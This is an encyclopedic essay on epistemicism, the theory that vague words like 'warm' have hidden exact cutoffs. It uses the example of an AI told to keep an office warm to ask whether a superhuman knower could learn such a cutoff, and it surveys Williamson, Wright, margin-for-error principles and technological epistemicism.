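# Epistemicism and whether a superhuman AI could know the exact boundary of a vague intention

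## Vague words and the claim that they have hidden cutoffs

Epistemicism is a theory of vagueness in the philosophy of language. Its defenders hold that a vague word such as "warm", "tall" or "heap" has an exact cutoff, just as "at least 20 degrees" does. On this view, speakers fix the cutoff by how they use the word but cannot find out where it is, and vagueness is this ignorance. The best-known defender is the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose book *Vagueness* appeared in 1994. Most people who encounter the theory find it hard to believe, but it remains in contention largely because its rivals have to give up something in logic or the theory of truth.

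Suppose a designer builds an AI to run the heating of an office and tells it to keep the office warm. At 24 degrees Celsius the AI is complying, and at 10 degrees it is not. The designer cannot say at exactly what temperature it starts to comply, and a survey of the office's workers would not produce an agreed answer. The AI might know much more than any of them about the air in the room, how English speakers use "warm", and the designer. If epistemicists are right, there is an exact temperature at which the AI starts to comply, and the question is whether the AI could know it.

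### Borderline cases and the sorites

An office at 19 degrees is probably a borderline case of "warm", meaning that informed, competent speakers cannot tell whether the word applies, even with a thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes absolute borderline cases, which no possible method of inquiry could settle, from relative ones, which are borderline only for a particular method. For example, someone judging by the feel of the air may be unable to tell whether an office is above 20 degrees, but a thermometer settles the question. Epistemicists disagree about which kind matters. According to Beall, in a review of Roy Sorensen's *Vagueness and Contradiction*, Sorensen counts only absolute borderline cases as vagueness, whereas Williamson tries to explain an ignorance that is relative to a system of cognition such as the human one.

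Borderline cases lead to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap"). The office could cool from 24.0 degrees to 10.0 in steps of a tenth of a degree, each too small for anyone there to feel.

1. An office at 24.0 degrees is warm.
2. If an office at one temperature in the series is warm, an office a tenth of a degree cooler is warm too.
3. So an office at 10.0 degrees is warm.

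Premise 2 extends the word from 24.0 to 23.9, then to 23.8, and after 140 applications to 10.0. The conclusion is plainly false and premise 1 is plainly true, so if the reasoning is valid, we have to reject premise 2.

Premise 2 is the claim that, at every step in the series, if this office is warm, the next is warm. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, denying a claim about every step means asserting that at least one step is an exception. A conditional is false in classical logic only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So if premise 2 is false, there is some temperature t in the series such that an office at t is warm and an office at t − 0.1 is not. In symbols, with W for "warm", the denial of ∀t (W(t) → W(t − 0.1)) is equivalent to ∃t (W(t) & ¬W(t − 0.1)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* reaches the same conclusion through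 the least number principle. If the temperatures are numbered from the top and some of them are not warm, there must be a first one that is not.

Strictly, this proves only that there is at least one point where the word stops applying. To show that there is a single cutoff, we must also assume that any office warmer than a warm office is itself warm, which few people would question.

Beall objects that Sorensen's version of this argument assumes classical logic from the start. Beall grants that if classical logic is non-negotiable, epistemicism is the best response to the sorites. But most people who find hidden cutoffs incredible have not committed to applying classical logic to vague words no matter what.

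Sorensen has another argument, which does not use the sorites. His example is two identical people who grow at the same rate, but it works as well with two identical offices that start cold and heat up at the same rate, with the heater in office A switched on a moment before the heater in office B. A process that starts earlier and runs at the same speed finishes earlier, so A becomes warm before B does. At some instant, then, A is warm and B is not, though the difference in their temperatures can be as small as one likes. Crispin Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, answers that the principle about finishing earlier holds only when the finish is no vaguer than the start. "Has begun to heat up" is close to precise, and "is warm" is not. That seems right as far as it goes, but it relies on a kind of vagueness that is more than ignorance, which the epistemicist denies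 exists.

### The argument for bivalence

A theorist who wants to do without cutoffs might give up bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, and let "The office is warm" be neither at 19 degrees. Williamson argues that nobody can coherently do this. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, lay the argument out line by line, and for the office it runs:

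1. Suppose that neither "The office is warm" nor "The office is not warm" is true.
2. "The office is warm" is true if and only if the office is warm, and "The office is not warm" is true if and only if the office is not warm.
3. Use step 2 to remove the talk of truth from step 1. The result is that the office is neither warm nor not warm.
4. So the office is not warm, and it is also not the case that the office is not warm. That is a contradiction.

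Wright objects to the move from step 2 to step 3. "If and only if" can mean that whenever one side is true, the other is too, or it can mean something stronger, that both sides always have the same status, whether true, false or neither. Someone who thinks some statements are neither true nor false can accept step 2 only in the weaker sense. On that view, "The office is warm" has no truth value at 19 degrees, but the claim that this sentence is true is false. Because the sentence and the claim differ in status, one cannot replace the other after a "neither" or a "not". Pelletier and Stainton make much the same point with truth tables for a three-valued logic.

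Williamson defends step 2 by arguing that, given what the sentence says, all it takes for it to be true is for the office to be warm. Anyone who reads step 2 weakly must explain how the sentence could fail to be true other than by the office failing to be warm. Wright finds this argument forceful. If it concerns thoughts instead of sentences, step 2 becomes "It is true that the office is warm if and only if the office is warm", and the two halves look like one thought expressed twice. On Wright's account, an opponent of bivalence has to insist that they are two thoughts. Wright sees no clear instability in that position, but this falls short of defending it.

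Wright's other, deeper objection is that two competent people may disagree about whether the office is warm at 19 degrees without either being at fault. If the sentence "the office is warm" had no truth value, both would be mistaken. So a borderline case is better thought of as left open, in a way consistent with either verdict. Someone who accepts this never makes the supposition in step 1, so Williamson's argument does not apply to them.

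It does not follow that they avoid hidden facts. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, gives an argument that never mentions truth. Either the office, at 19 degrees, is warm or it is not. We do not know that it is, and we do not know that it is not. So either way, there is something we do not know. The only logical principle the argument uses is excluded middle, that either a thing is so or it is not so, and Wright's open-minded theorist has to avoid asserting it for this office.

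The dispute is over whether classical logic holds for vague words. Williamson argues for keeping it because it is superior in "simplicity, power, past success, and integration with theories in other domains". Pelletier and Stainton reply that epistemicism may save classical logic but ruin its usefulness. If tiny changes in use are constantly altering what words mean, then for all anyone knows a word means one thing in an argument's premises and something slightly different in its conclusion. This is a problem but probably a small one, since a tiny shift in the meaning of "warm" could undermine only arguments that depend on offices very near the cutoff.

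### How use could fix a cutoff

If "warm" stops applying at exactly 19.3 degrees, something must determine that cutoff. That temperature is not a natural boundary like the freezing point of water. Epistemicists say the cutoff is determined by how speakers use the word, including everything they say with it and everything they are disposed to say. On Williamson's view, as *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes it, a language has one uniquely correct sharp interpretation, and use determines which one it is.

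For that to work, there must also be a rule by which the way people use a word fixes its meaning. A toy example is the rule that "warm" applies at exactly those temperatures at which more than half of competent speakers would call an office warm. Epistemicists do not propose this as the real rule, but it shows that wavering and inconsistent usage can yield a sharp cutoff, because the number of speakers who would call the office warm at a given temperature is still exact.

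Wright's main complaint is that epistemicists have no real account to replace the toy one. He asks what in our attitudes, intentions or practices could settle that "tall" begins at exactly 5 feet 10 13/31 inches. The difficulty is clearer with new words. *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness* describes someone who casually coins "bink" for a shade of pink often found on houses in Bermuda. The epistemicist seems bound to say that the coiner has, at that moment and unknowingly, given "bink" exact boundaries, though the word has hardly been used yet.

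On page 208 of *Vagueness*, Williamson answers the worry that use leaves some cases open. He thinks the worry wrongly assumes that a sentence needs something to make it false just as it needs something to make it true. In his view, an utterance that says something is false if use does not make it true. *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names* (Weatherson 2003) calls this a "parasitic" strategy. The epistemicist takes an opponent's theory of which sentences are true, false and indeterminate, accepts its account of the true ones and classes all the rest as false. Suppose the opponent's theory is that use makes "The office is warm" true from 20.5 degrees up and false below 17, and settles nothing in between. Then at 19 degrees the sentence is false, and the cutoff is at 20.5.

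Use does not make "The office is not warm" true at 19 degrees either, so if the default applied to that sentence as well, both it and "The office is warm" would be false. Weatherson fixes this problem on Williamson's behalf by applying the default only to simple sentences and working out the compound ones from them. "The office is not warm" is then true because "The office is warm" is false.

Even so, Weatherson thinks the strategy fails for vague names. It is unsettled exactly which atoms belong to Kilimanjaro, so use does not make any sentence of the form "Kilimanjaro has exactly this mass" true. These sentences are simple, so by the default they are all false. Yet the mountain has some mass, and epistemicists in particular must agree that one of the sentences is true. "The office" in the designer's instruction raises the same problem if one asks which cubic centimetres of air by the open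 door belong to it.

In a related case, Williamson imagines a new word, "dommal", with two stipulations: it applies to all dogs and to nothing that is not a mammal. Most people would think this leaves open whether a cat is a dommal, but Williamson is content to deny that it is. Wright objects with an example from ordinary life, in which a hiring committee decides to interview Jones and to interview nobody without a doctorate, and then adjourns. It would be odd to conclude that Dr Smith will not get an interview. An epistemicist can reply that the committee's work is unfinished, whereas a word already in use has whatever meaning it has today. That reply suits "warm" better than "dommal", whose inventor may well have meant to decide about cats later.

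The most serious doubt about the default is whether it produces an exact cutoff at all. In the example it did so only because the zone in which use made "warm" true already had an exact edge, at 20.5 degrees. If that edge had been blurred, "everything else is false" would have been blurred too, so the default presupposes the sharpness it is meant to explain. Williamson's further point, that two communities could not differ in what they mean without differing somewhere in use, does not help, because it would hold equally if both meant something blurred. But Williamson's opponents have a problem with sharp lines too. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on vagueness points out that a buffer zone between true and false only moves the sharp line to the edge of the buffer. The default is a good reply to a theorist who accepts such an edge, but it yields no exact cutoff if the theorist lets the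 edge blur.

Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, defends a version of epistemicism without a single cutoff. Watson keeps bivalence and our ignorance of borderline cases, but holds that in the grey zone the cases to which a word applies are scattered among those to which it does not, like the dots in a wall that seems to shade from black to white but is made of black and white dots. An office might be warm at 19.3 degrees, not warm at 19.2 and warm again at 19.1. The second premise of the sorites is still false, with many counterexamples, but no single point divides the warm temperatures from the rest. Watson argues that use determines meaning and that use in borderline cases is chaotic, so meaning should be chaotic there too.

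That inference is weak. An orderly rule can take chaotic use as its input, as the toy majority rule shows, and erratic individual answers often average out smoothly. Scattered cases are not hard to imagine for a word like "bald", which depends on the arrangement of hair as well as the amount. But if temperature alone decides what counts as "warm", Watson has to allow that one office can be warm while another at a slightly higher temperature is not, which is about as hard to accept as a hidden cutoff.

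### What a superhuman knower could know better

Here, a superhuman knower is an AI or other being that knows far more than any person about how people use words, about the rule by which that use determines meaning, or both. Such a knower might know three things better than the designer does.

Knowing the temperature does not settle the question, since the people in the office could read the thermometer and still did not know the answer. A more precise reading, such as 19.0000 degrees instead of 19, would not help.

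An AI might also know the pattern of use from a record of far more speech than anyone hears in a lifetime, and might predict what each speaker would say at each tenth of a degree. Under the toy rule, it could then find the cutoff by counting the speakers who would apply the word at each temperature, but it would need to know that this was the rule. Two AIs with the same complete record would name different temperatures if one required a bare majority and the other two thirds.

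Epistemicists disagree about the remaining element, the rule that takes use to meaning. Watson imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers and counts a statement as true unless they reach a consensus that it is false, which is the reverse of Williamson's default. On the earlier figures, the same pattern of use makes the office at 19 degrees "not warm" under Williamson's default, but would make it warm under Watson's if the jury could not agree.

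Williamson's *Précis of 'Vagueness'* (1997) explains why we cannot know in borderline cases by appeal to margin-for-error principles, rather than a mere lack of information. These principles hold, roughly, that one can know something in a case only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar cases. Yli-Vakkuri (2016) describes the obstacle as one facing "us (and ... creatures relevantly like us)". Whether an AI that knew the whole pattern of use and the rule would still be relevantly like us depends on how the margin-for-error explanation works.

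## Why speakers cannot know where the cutoff lies

On the usual picture of vagueness, which Wright likens to a blurred shadow, nobody finds the cutoff for "warm" because the word has no exact edge. Epistemicists think it has one, so they must explain why nobody finds it. Williamson's explanation begins with a kind of ignorance that has nothing to do with language.

### Knowing something roughly

Domosławski (2024), in *The omniscient speaker puzzle*, gives the example of a tree with 10,000 leaves. Someone looking up at it can know that it has more than 100 leaves and fewer than a million, but not exactly how many. If they guess 10,000, the guess is true but too lucky to be knowledge. Williamson explains this by safety, the condition that one knows something only if one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.

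Domosławski describes two ways the guess could easily have been wrong. The tree might have had 10,001 leaves, and the guesser, who cannot see the difference, would still have said 10,000. Or the tree might have had the same 10,000 leaves, and the guesser, looking in the same way, might have said 10,001.

Safety leads to margin-for-error principles. Suppose the tree has 10,000 leaves and the observer can judge the number by eye only to within 2,000. A tree with 8,000 leaves would have looked the same and prompted the same beliefs. The belief that the tree has at least 9,000 leaves is therefore true but could easily have been false, so the observer does not know it. The observer can know that the tree has at least 8,000 leaves, because that is true in all sufficiently similar cases, as a margin-for-error principle requires.

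Williamson concedes, in a passage that Domosławski quotes, that "we cannot specify in a non-circular way how similar a case must be" to count as sufficiently similar. We count a case as similar enough partly because we think that an error in it would prevent knowledge in the case at hand. Domosławski also discusses the philosopher Adam Sennet's objection that circular explanations do not explain much. Williamson replies that the account is meant to bring out the structure of knowledge, and agrees that anyone who used it to decide hard cases would probably get some of them wrong. So the theory gives a reason to expect a margin, but we cannot use it to establish that the margin is 2,000 leaves.

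Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that the argument for these margins fails when the quantity is the same in all close cases. For example, a factory might always attach exactly 10,000 leaves to its artificial trees. No similar case has 8,000 leaves, so the belief that a tree has at least 9,000 could not easily have been false. But an observer knows the number of leaves on the artificial tree no more exactly than on the real one. Domosławski's other kind of error still applies, since an observer who settles on "at least 9,000" by eye could as easily have settled on "at least 11,000". This matters for vagueness because what counts as warm seems to be at least as constant as the number of leaves on the artificial tree.

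### Truths that could not have been false

Suppose an office worker has a perfect thermometer, which reads 20.5 degrees. The worker knows the temperature and wonders only whether 20.5 degrees is warm for an ordinary office on an ordinary working day. If 20.5 degrees is warm, it is necessarily warm. If the heating had broken down, the office would have been at some other temperature, but 20.5 degrees would still have been warm.

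Dorr points out that no ordinary margin-for-error principle can explain our failure to know a truth of this kind. Under such a principle, the worker can know that 20.5 degrees is warm only if it is warm in all similar situations. It is warm in every situation, so this requirement is met, but the worker still does not know.

Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* (2016), accepts the point and gives an example. It is vague whether 17 is small, but if it is small it is necessarily small, and if it is not small it is necessarily not small. He adds that the difficulty also arises in mathematics, where truths could not have been false but people can still believe them without knowing them. If an error had to be a case in which the very thing one believes is false, every true mathematical belief would count as safe, however foolishly one had formed it.

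Williamson's solution is to consider differences in what words mean as well as differences in the facts. Someone who says "Jack is bald" might have said something false in two ways. Jack might have had more hair, or his scalp might have been just as it is while people used "bald" slightly differently, so that it meant bald*, a slightly more demanding condition that Jack does not meet. In his 1994 book (p. 231), Williamson proposed that vagueness blocks knowledge through close cases of the second kind, where the meaning differs but the relevant facts do not.

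If the cutoff for "warm" is 20.4 degrees, the worker who says "20.5 degrees is warm" speaks truly. But if people had used the word slightly more sparingly, the cutoff might have been 20.6. The worker would have seen the same reading and said the same sentence just as confidently, but it would have been false. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes the problem from the speaker's side: "I could easily have uttered the very same words falsely".

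John Hawthorne named this feature of words semantic plasticity. *Epistemicism and modality* (Yli-Vakkuri 2016) defines it for sentences: a sentence is semantically plastic if it would have had a different meaning had people used some of its words very slightly differently in certain ways. Plasticity prevents knowledge of the cutoff because speakers are insensitive to these changes in meaning, and Domosławski includes this insensitivity in the definition. The parents of the tennis player Venus Williams could easily have named her "Serena", and the name would then have referred to Venus instead of her sister. But people would have known about that change, so this kind of plasticity does not produce vagueness.

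Under the toy majority rule from the previous section, the cutoff can change without speakers noticing. Suppose 501 of 1,001 speakers would call an office warm at 20.4 degrees, but only 500 would at 20.3. A majority is 501, so the cutoff is 20.4. If one of the 501 had grown up in a hotter house and applied the word only from 20.5 upwards, the count at 20.4 would have been 500 and the cutoff would have been 20.5. The other 1,000 speakers would have had no reason to change anything they say, and most would never have met that person.

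Dorr states the principle that Williamson needs in place of the ordinary one. If someone knows something through a particular judgement, they judge something true in every sufficiently similar situation in which they make that judgement. The version for sentences, metalinguistic safety, requires that the sentence someone accepts could not easily have expressed something false.

Dorr has doubts about the wording because it treats a judgement as a sort of inner utterance, an event that could have occurred with a different content. Someone who thinks a belief is just an attitude to a particular proposition will not understand how "the same judgement" could be about something else. Dorr suggests speaking of mechanisms instead, so that one knows something only if the mechanism behind the belief could not easily have produced a false one. But we then need a reason to think that no mechanism available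 to us could produce the belief that chartreuse is yellow without producing false beliefs in the nearby cases.

There is a good reason why the worker, at least, cannot know where the cutoff lies. Whatever leads the worker to say "warm" at 20.5 degrees, whether sensation, habit or a memory of how colleagues talk, would have had the same effect if a few strangers had talked a little differently. So the worker would have made the same judgement even if the cutoff had moved.

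All this depends on the claim that cutoffs are unstable, which many theorists of vagueness reject. Mahtani (2004), in *The instability of vague terms*, argues that rejecting it is the wrong way to attack Williamson, though the paper offers another. It does seem wrong if the theorist's only reason for rejecting the claim is that cutoffs don't exist. Epistemicists were challenged to explain why people would be ignorant of cutoffs if there were any, so they can assume in their answer that cutoffs exist. They can also assume that nothing in nature keeps the cutoff for "warm" from moving.

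### The office example in figures

Suppose an office is warm at 20.4 degrees and above and not warm below that. Suppose also that differences in how people use "warm", too small for anyone to notice, could have put the cutoff anywhere from 20.1 to 20.7. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the range is probably too narrow, since people hesitate over "warm" across a wider one.

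A worker who judges the temperature by feel, to within 0.5 degrees, knows that the office is warm only if "The office is warm" expresses a truth in every similar case. In the least favourable case, the air is 0.5 degrees cooler than it actually is and the cutoff is 20.7, so the office has to be at 21.2 degrees or more. The worker knows that the office is not warm only if "The office is not warm" is true even when the air is 0.5 degrees warmer and the cutoff is 20.1, so the office has to be below 19.6. Between 19.6 and 21.2, the worker cannot tell whether the office is warm.

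Let c be the cutoff, s the most it could easily have differed by, and e the most the worker could easily misjudge the temperature t by. The worker can know that the office is warm only if t ≥ c + s + e, and that it is not warm only if t < c − s − e. Here c is 20.4, s is 0.3 and e is 0.5.

A perfect thermometer reduces e to zero. This shrinks the gap in the worker's knowledge to the range from 20.1 to 20.7, and no instrument can shrink it further, because the rest comes from s. Only the doubt within this range is due to the vagueness of "warm". Temperatures from 19.6 to 20.1 and from 20.7 to 21.2 are doubtful only for people without a thermometer. As Yli-Vakkuri notes, the possibility that the physical measurements were different may also prevent knowledge, but this obstacle is distinct from the one vagueness presents.

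Adding the 0.3 to the 0.5 assumes that a case is still similar enough to matter when both things go as wrong as they easily could. Williamson allows that a case may differ from ours in both respects, but the theory doesn't specify how to combine the two differences. If they combined like distances at right angles on a map, the outer limits would be about 19.8 and 21.0 instead.

Suppose the worker now guesses the cutoff and says that offices are warm from exactly 20.4 degrees upwards. The guess is correct, but if the cutoff had been anything else, the same sentence would have expressed something false. This makes the guess about as unsafe as guessing that the tree has exactly 10,000 leaves. The worker also cannot know both the limits of the inner range and that the cutoff is in the middle of it, since anyone who knew both could work out that the cutoff is 20.4.

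### The four obstacles

Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, find four obstacles in Williamson's book to knowing the cutoff of a vague word:

1. We do not know the whole pattern of use.
2. The pattern could easily have been different.
3. We do not know the rule from use to meaning.
4. Use contains errors.

Kerr and Scharp take Williamson's main argument to be that use could easily have varied, and most of his critics have concentrated on it. But variation in use would not by itself keep anyone from knowing where the cutoff lies. If a speaker's verdicts moved whenever the cutoff did, they would be true in all the nearby cases. The other obstacles help to explain why nobody's verdicts move with the cutoff.

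A speaker hears only a tiny part of how people use a word, so, Williamson writes, "you have no way of surveying that pattern in all its details". He thinks this holds even for what one person means by a word. What you mean by "thin" depends on your use of the word as a whole, not only on what you would say now, in your present mood, and you cannot survey all of your own use either.

Someone who knew the whole pattern of use would also need the rule that takes use to meaning. Williamson denies that either majority or unanimous assent marks the line between truth and falsity, and says that no algorithm takes us from use to meaning. He suggests that meaning may depend on use "in an unsurveyably chaotic way". Kerr and Scharp complain that he never argues for this, which is a fair complaint about the suggestion that nobody could grasp the rule. But to explain the ignorance of ordinary speakers,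 he needs only the much weaker claim that they do not know the rule, which nobody disputes. This leaves open whether the obstacles would also stop a better-informed knower. Kerr and Scharp believe that technology can overcome them.

Speakers' errors make it harder to infer a word's cutoff from how people use it. Some people call an office warm because they have just climbed the stairs or are sitting in the sun. Such errors need not cancel out. Williamson's example is "thin", where some people may characteristically look thinner than they are, and there may be common misconceptions about what shapes and sizes are normal. One could ask instead what speakers would say if they had perfect information, but Williamson objects that this would swamp normal speakers with more measurements and statistics than they can handle. He adds that an epistemically ideal speaker's verdicts would perhaps be an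 infallible guide, but such a speaker might already know whether the word applies, which is the knowledge we lack.

An objection from Yli-Vakkuri shows how much it matters that speakers do not know the rule. Consider the sentence "If people use 'warm' in exactly this way, then 20.5 degrees is warm", where "exactly this way" stands for a complete and precise record of actual use. The sentence is true, but nobody knows it. Yet shifts in use cannot make it express a falsehood. If people use "warm" as they actually do, the second half has its actual meaning and is true. If they use the word differently, the first half is false, and in classical logic that makes the whole conditional true. So anyone who accepts the sentence is right in every nearby case, and semantic plasticity does not seem to explain why nobody knows it.

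Williamson replies that someone who accepts this sentence without knowing the rule could easily have accepted a similar one that is false. If people had used "warm" a little differently, so that the cutoff was 20.6, the record of use in the first half of the sentence would have been slightly different. The same person would have accepted the new sentence in much the same way, and it would have been false. This explanation requires both that "warm" is plastic and that the person's way of forming beliefs about records of use does not separate the true conditionals from the false ones. The second requirement concerns method, like the point that someone looking up at the artificial tree might have said 10,001.

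In Williamson's view, people can know what a vague word means without knowing its cutoff. They understand a word once they have fully learned to use it as their community does, provided that this shared use gives the word a meaning. The office workers have learned to use "warm" as their neighbours do, and they correctly apply it at 24 degrees and withhold it at 10. They also know that "warm" applies to an office just when the office is warm. That sentence is safe, because if the cutoff had been 20.6, "warm" would have had the new meaning in both places and the sentence would still have been true. Williamson's standard for understanding is low, but if understanding required knowing the cutoff, nobody would ever have understood a vague word.

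### Gómez-Torrente's objection

Mario Gómez-Torrente has argued that margin-for-error principles give no good reason to think that cutoffs are unknowable. Williamson has used more than one kind of principle. In the office example, one kind might be about neighbouring temperatures: if someone knows that an office at one temperature is warm, then an office a tenth of a degree cooler is warm too. Another kind might be about sentences, as metalinguistic safety is. Gómez-Torrente suspects that the justification for both kinds rests on an equivocation.

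The word most open to this charge is "wrong". If the observer of the tree could easily have been wrong in believing that it has at least 9,000 leaves, that belief could easily have been false. The worker could easily have been wrong in saying "20.5 degrees is warm" even though the belief the worker actually holds could not have been false. The error would have been to hold a different belief, that 20.5 degrees is warm*, and express it in the same words. If we accept that knowledge excludes easy error because of the leaf case, it does not obviously follow that knowledge excludes this other sort of error. It is unclear why the possibility that I might have held a different, mistaken belief should count against the one I hold.

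The best reply comes from Williamson's treatment of mathematics. He imagines someone who irrationally settles on a mathematical proposition that happens to be true. Suppose this person decides, without trying any division, that 1,003 is not prime. The belief is true, since 17 times 59 is 1,003, and it could not have been false. The sentence "1,003 is not prime" also has a precise meaning that would not easily have shifted. But the belief is not knowledge, and the natural explanation is that the person could as easily have decided that 1,009 is not prime, which is false. Here a mistake about one proposition counts against a belief in another because the person would have reached both in a similar way.

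So we already need the broader sense of "wrong" for reasons unrelated to vagueness. It also fits the case of the leaves, since an observer who judges by eye that there are 10,000 might have judged by the same method that there are 10,001. If safety always concerns whether the way a belief was formed could easily have led to error, Williamson can use "wrong" in one sense throughout, and the charge of equivocation fails.

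The reply has a drawback, since it depends heavily on which ways of forming beliefs count as similar. If we describe the worker's method broadly, as going by one's sense of the word, it leads to error in nearby cases. If we describe it as accepting whatever "warm" expresses at 20.5 degrees given precisely the actual pattern of use, it never leads to error. The second description is plainly artificial for a worker who has no idea what the actual pattern is, so the broad description is the right one for the worker, and the explanation of the worker's ignorance stands.

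Gómez-Torrente also argues that one of Williamson's two kinds of principle, the one about neighbouring temperatures, has unacceptable consequences once people know things about their own knowledge. Suppose someone knows that an office at 24.0 degrees is warm, and knows that they know it. If they also know the principle, they can infer, and so come to know, that an office at 23.9 degrees is warm. By the principle again, an office at 23.8 degrees is warm. Each further layer of knowledge lowers the temperature by another tenth of a degree, so 37 layers lead to the false conclusion that an office at 20.3 degrees is warm. With a margin of 0.3 degrees, the most by which the cutoff could easily have differed, 13 layers are enough to reach a false conclusion.

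Williamson can answer that the layers of knowledge run out. Domosławski mentions that Williamson's account of safety is meant to bring out, among other things, that people can know something without knowing that they know it. On that view, someone in an office at 24.0 degrees can know that it is warm and know that they know, but cannot have every further layer of knowledge. It is strange that the knowledge should stop at a particular layer that nobody could identify, but this strangeness comes from margins for error in general and would arise for leaves too. *Knowing to infinity* describes a margin-for-error principle as plausible and notes that it is in tension with the idea that we have every layer of knowledge about whatever we know. Someone who rejects epistemicism but accepts such margins has the same problem. Williamson concluded in *Epistemicist models* (2002) that Gómez-Torrente had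 helped to clarify the fine structure of vagueness without undermining the epistemicist interpretation of it.

Gómez-Torrente's other argument is harder to answer. He argues that the remaining kind of principle is compatible with the falsity of epistemicism, given assumptions an epistemicist could accept. Metalinguistic safety illustrates how this could be, since it rules out knowledge only where the sentence one accepts could easily have expressed something false. To explain why speakers cannot know the cutoff, Williamson must also claim that people could easily have used the word differently and that the person judging would not have adjusted to the difference. Both claims are plausible for the office worker, but neither follows from the principle. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, go further and find the explanation unsatisfactory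 even assuming that vague words have cutoffs.

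## The view that the ignorance is a human limit

According to Williamson, office workers cannot find the cutoff for "warm" because of their own limitations. Another kind of being might not share those limitations, so his explanation does not show that nobody could find the cutoff, and he does not claim that it does.

### Whom the claim covers

Descriptions of epistemicism often go further. *Vagueness Inconsistency Interpretation* (2023) mentions theories on which a borderline statement is true or false "even though it is impossible, in principle, to know which". Kerr and Scharp introduce epistemicism as the view that cutoffs are "unknowable". Most readers would take both phrases to cover every possible mind.

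Williamson is more cautious in *Vagueness* (p. 212). Suppose someone's exact measurements make them a borderline case of "thin". Williamson writes that the epistemicist "has no special reason to deny" that a being with powers greater than any we can imagine could know whether this person is thin. The epistemicist has no special reason to assert it either. The theory requires only that "This person is thin" is true or false and that "we humans have no idea how to find out which". So a case that is borderline for us may not be borderline for such a being.

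This neutrality fits Williamson's explanation. To show that the workers cannot know that 20.5 degrees is warm, he needs the premise that they would have made the same judgement if the cutoff had been 20.6. We have good evidence for that premise because we know how people learn words, but we have no such evidence about a being we cannot imagine. It might notice every shift in the cutoff, or it might face obstacles of its own.

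Williamson limits the claim in the same way in other writings. In *What makes it a heap?* (1996), he writes that a vague expression has boundaries whose location "speakers of the language cannot recognise". In his 2016 reply to Yli-Vakkuri, he describes borderline cases as "unavoidable ignorance for a special sort of reason", namely that a word's actual meaning differs from other meanings it might have had in ways that native speakers cannot detect. An AI that could detect those differences would not be ignorant for that reason.

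"Unknowable" here is like "inaudible". We call a dog whistle inaudible even though dogs can hear it. Similarly, 20.5 degrees can be a borderline case of "warm" for the office workers even if some other being knows that it is warm.

Williamson says that the cognitive capacities of creatures outside the speech community are "simply not to the point". His reason seems to be that a theory of vagueness must explain how a word's own speakers use it. The workers would hesitate at 19 degrees, disagree with one another and find each step in the sorites plausible whether or not a being elsewhere knew the cutoff. If that being's knowledge counted, "warm" would stop being vague when the being came into existence, even though the workers would use the word as before.

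The point affects how epistemicists should state their principles. Magidor, in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, relies on the principle that if it is known that p, then "p" is definite, and so not borderline. If "known" means known by anyone, one well-informed AI could make "The office is warm" a clear case for everybody. Page 212 suggests a narrower principle, that what someone knows is definite for them. Magidor holds the original principle because a statement that was both borderline and known would undermine the central idea of the epistemic theory. The narrower version also avoids this problem, since no statement is borderline for a person who knows it.

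The dismissal of outsiders may not apply to the AI that runs the office heating, because it talks with the workers all day and is less clearly an outsider than a creature on another planet. If its use of "warm" helps fix the word's meaning, its abilities are relevant.

Wright thought that Williamson should say more definitely whether it is possible to find the cutoff of a vague word. He imagined a series of canes, from under 5 feet 6 inches to over 6 feet 6 inches, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Someone judging by eye cannot find the last cane that is less than 6 feet long, for the reason Williamson gives, but anyone can find it by measuring. So a margin for error explains only why we cannot find a cutoff by our usual means of judging. If no means could find the cutoff for "warm", Williamson has not explained why. If some means could, he should explain how anyone might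 learn enough about what "warm" stands for to identify that means. This is easy with the canes, because we know exactly what "less than 6 feet long" stands for and can see that measuring is appropriate.

The first half of Wright's challenge is not a problem for a theorist who is neutral about other beings, but the second half is stronger. Williamson can decline to say how a being might find the cutoff, since his theory is about speakers. If he does, though, he gives us no reason to think that any being could find it.

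### Technological epistemicism

Kerr and Scharp try to supply such a reason. They start from surveillance capitalism, the business model in which companies such as Google and Facebook collect data about people's behaviour and sell the results to advertisers. They defend three theses:

1. The information these companies collect makes possible exactly what epistemicists say is impossible. So if epistemicism is true, vagueness is coming to an end.
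2. It is better to conclude that vagueness remains, that the information is knowable and that epistemicism is false. A nearby view, which they call technological epistemicism, might be true. It holds that vagueness is ignorance but that technology such as AI can and does reduce it.
3. Whether people trust an AI's reports about their words will depend on how well someone can explain the AI.

One objection to the first thesis is that if people can come to know the cutoffs, there was never any vagueness to end. Kerr and Scharp reply that the epistemicist's "cannot know" expresses technological impossibility, as in "humans cannot travel to another solar system". What is technologically impossible changes with time. For example, Leibniz could not have used Microsoft Word, but Bill Gates could. On their view, "warm" is vague as long as nobody can collect and process the relevant information, and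 it will stop being vague once somebody can.

Kerr and Scharp cite page 212 in support of this reading. It fits the passage in one respect, since both make the limit a human one. But Williamson describes a being with greater cognitive powers, whereas Kerr and Scharp discuss what people can do with machines. It seems fair to count what people learn with machines, since nobody objects to counting what they learn with thermometers. Still, the two ideas differ when a machine knows something that its owners do not.

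In 2022, Kerr and Scharp imagined an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary". A user points a phone at a wall and asks whether it is mauve, and the app answers that it is lavender. Kerr and Scharp think such an app is likely in the near future, and that the epistemicist has to show that it is impossible. An AI assistant on a phone will now answer such a question, but that is little evidence that its answers are right in borderline cases, which is the point at issue.

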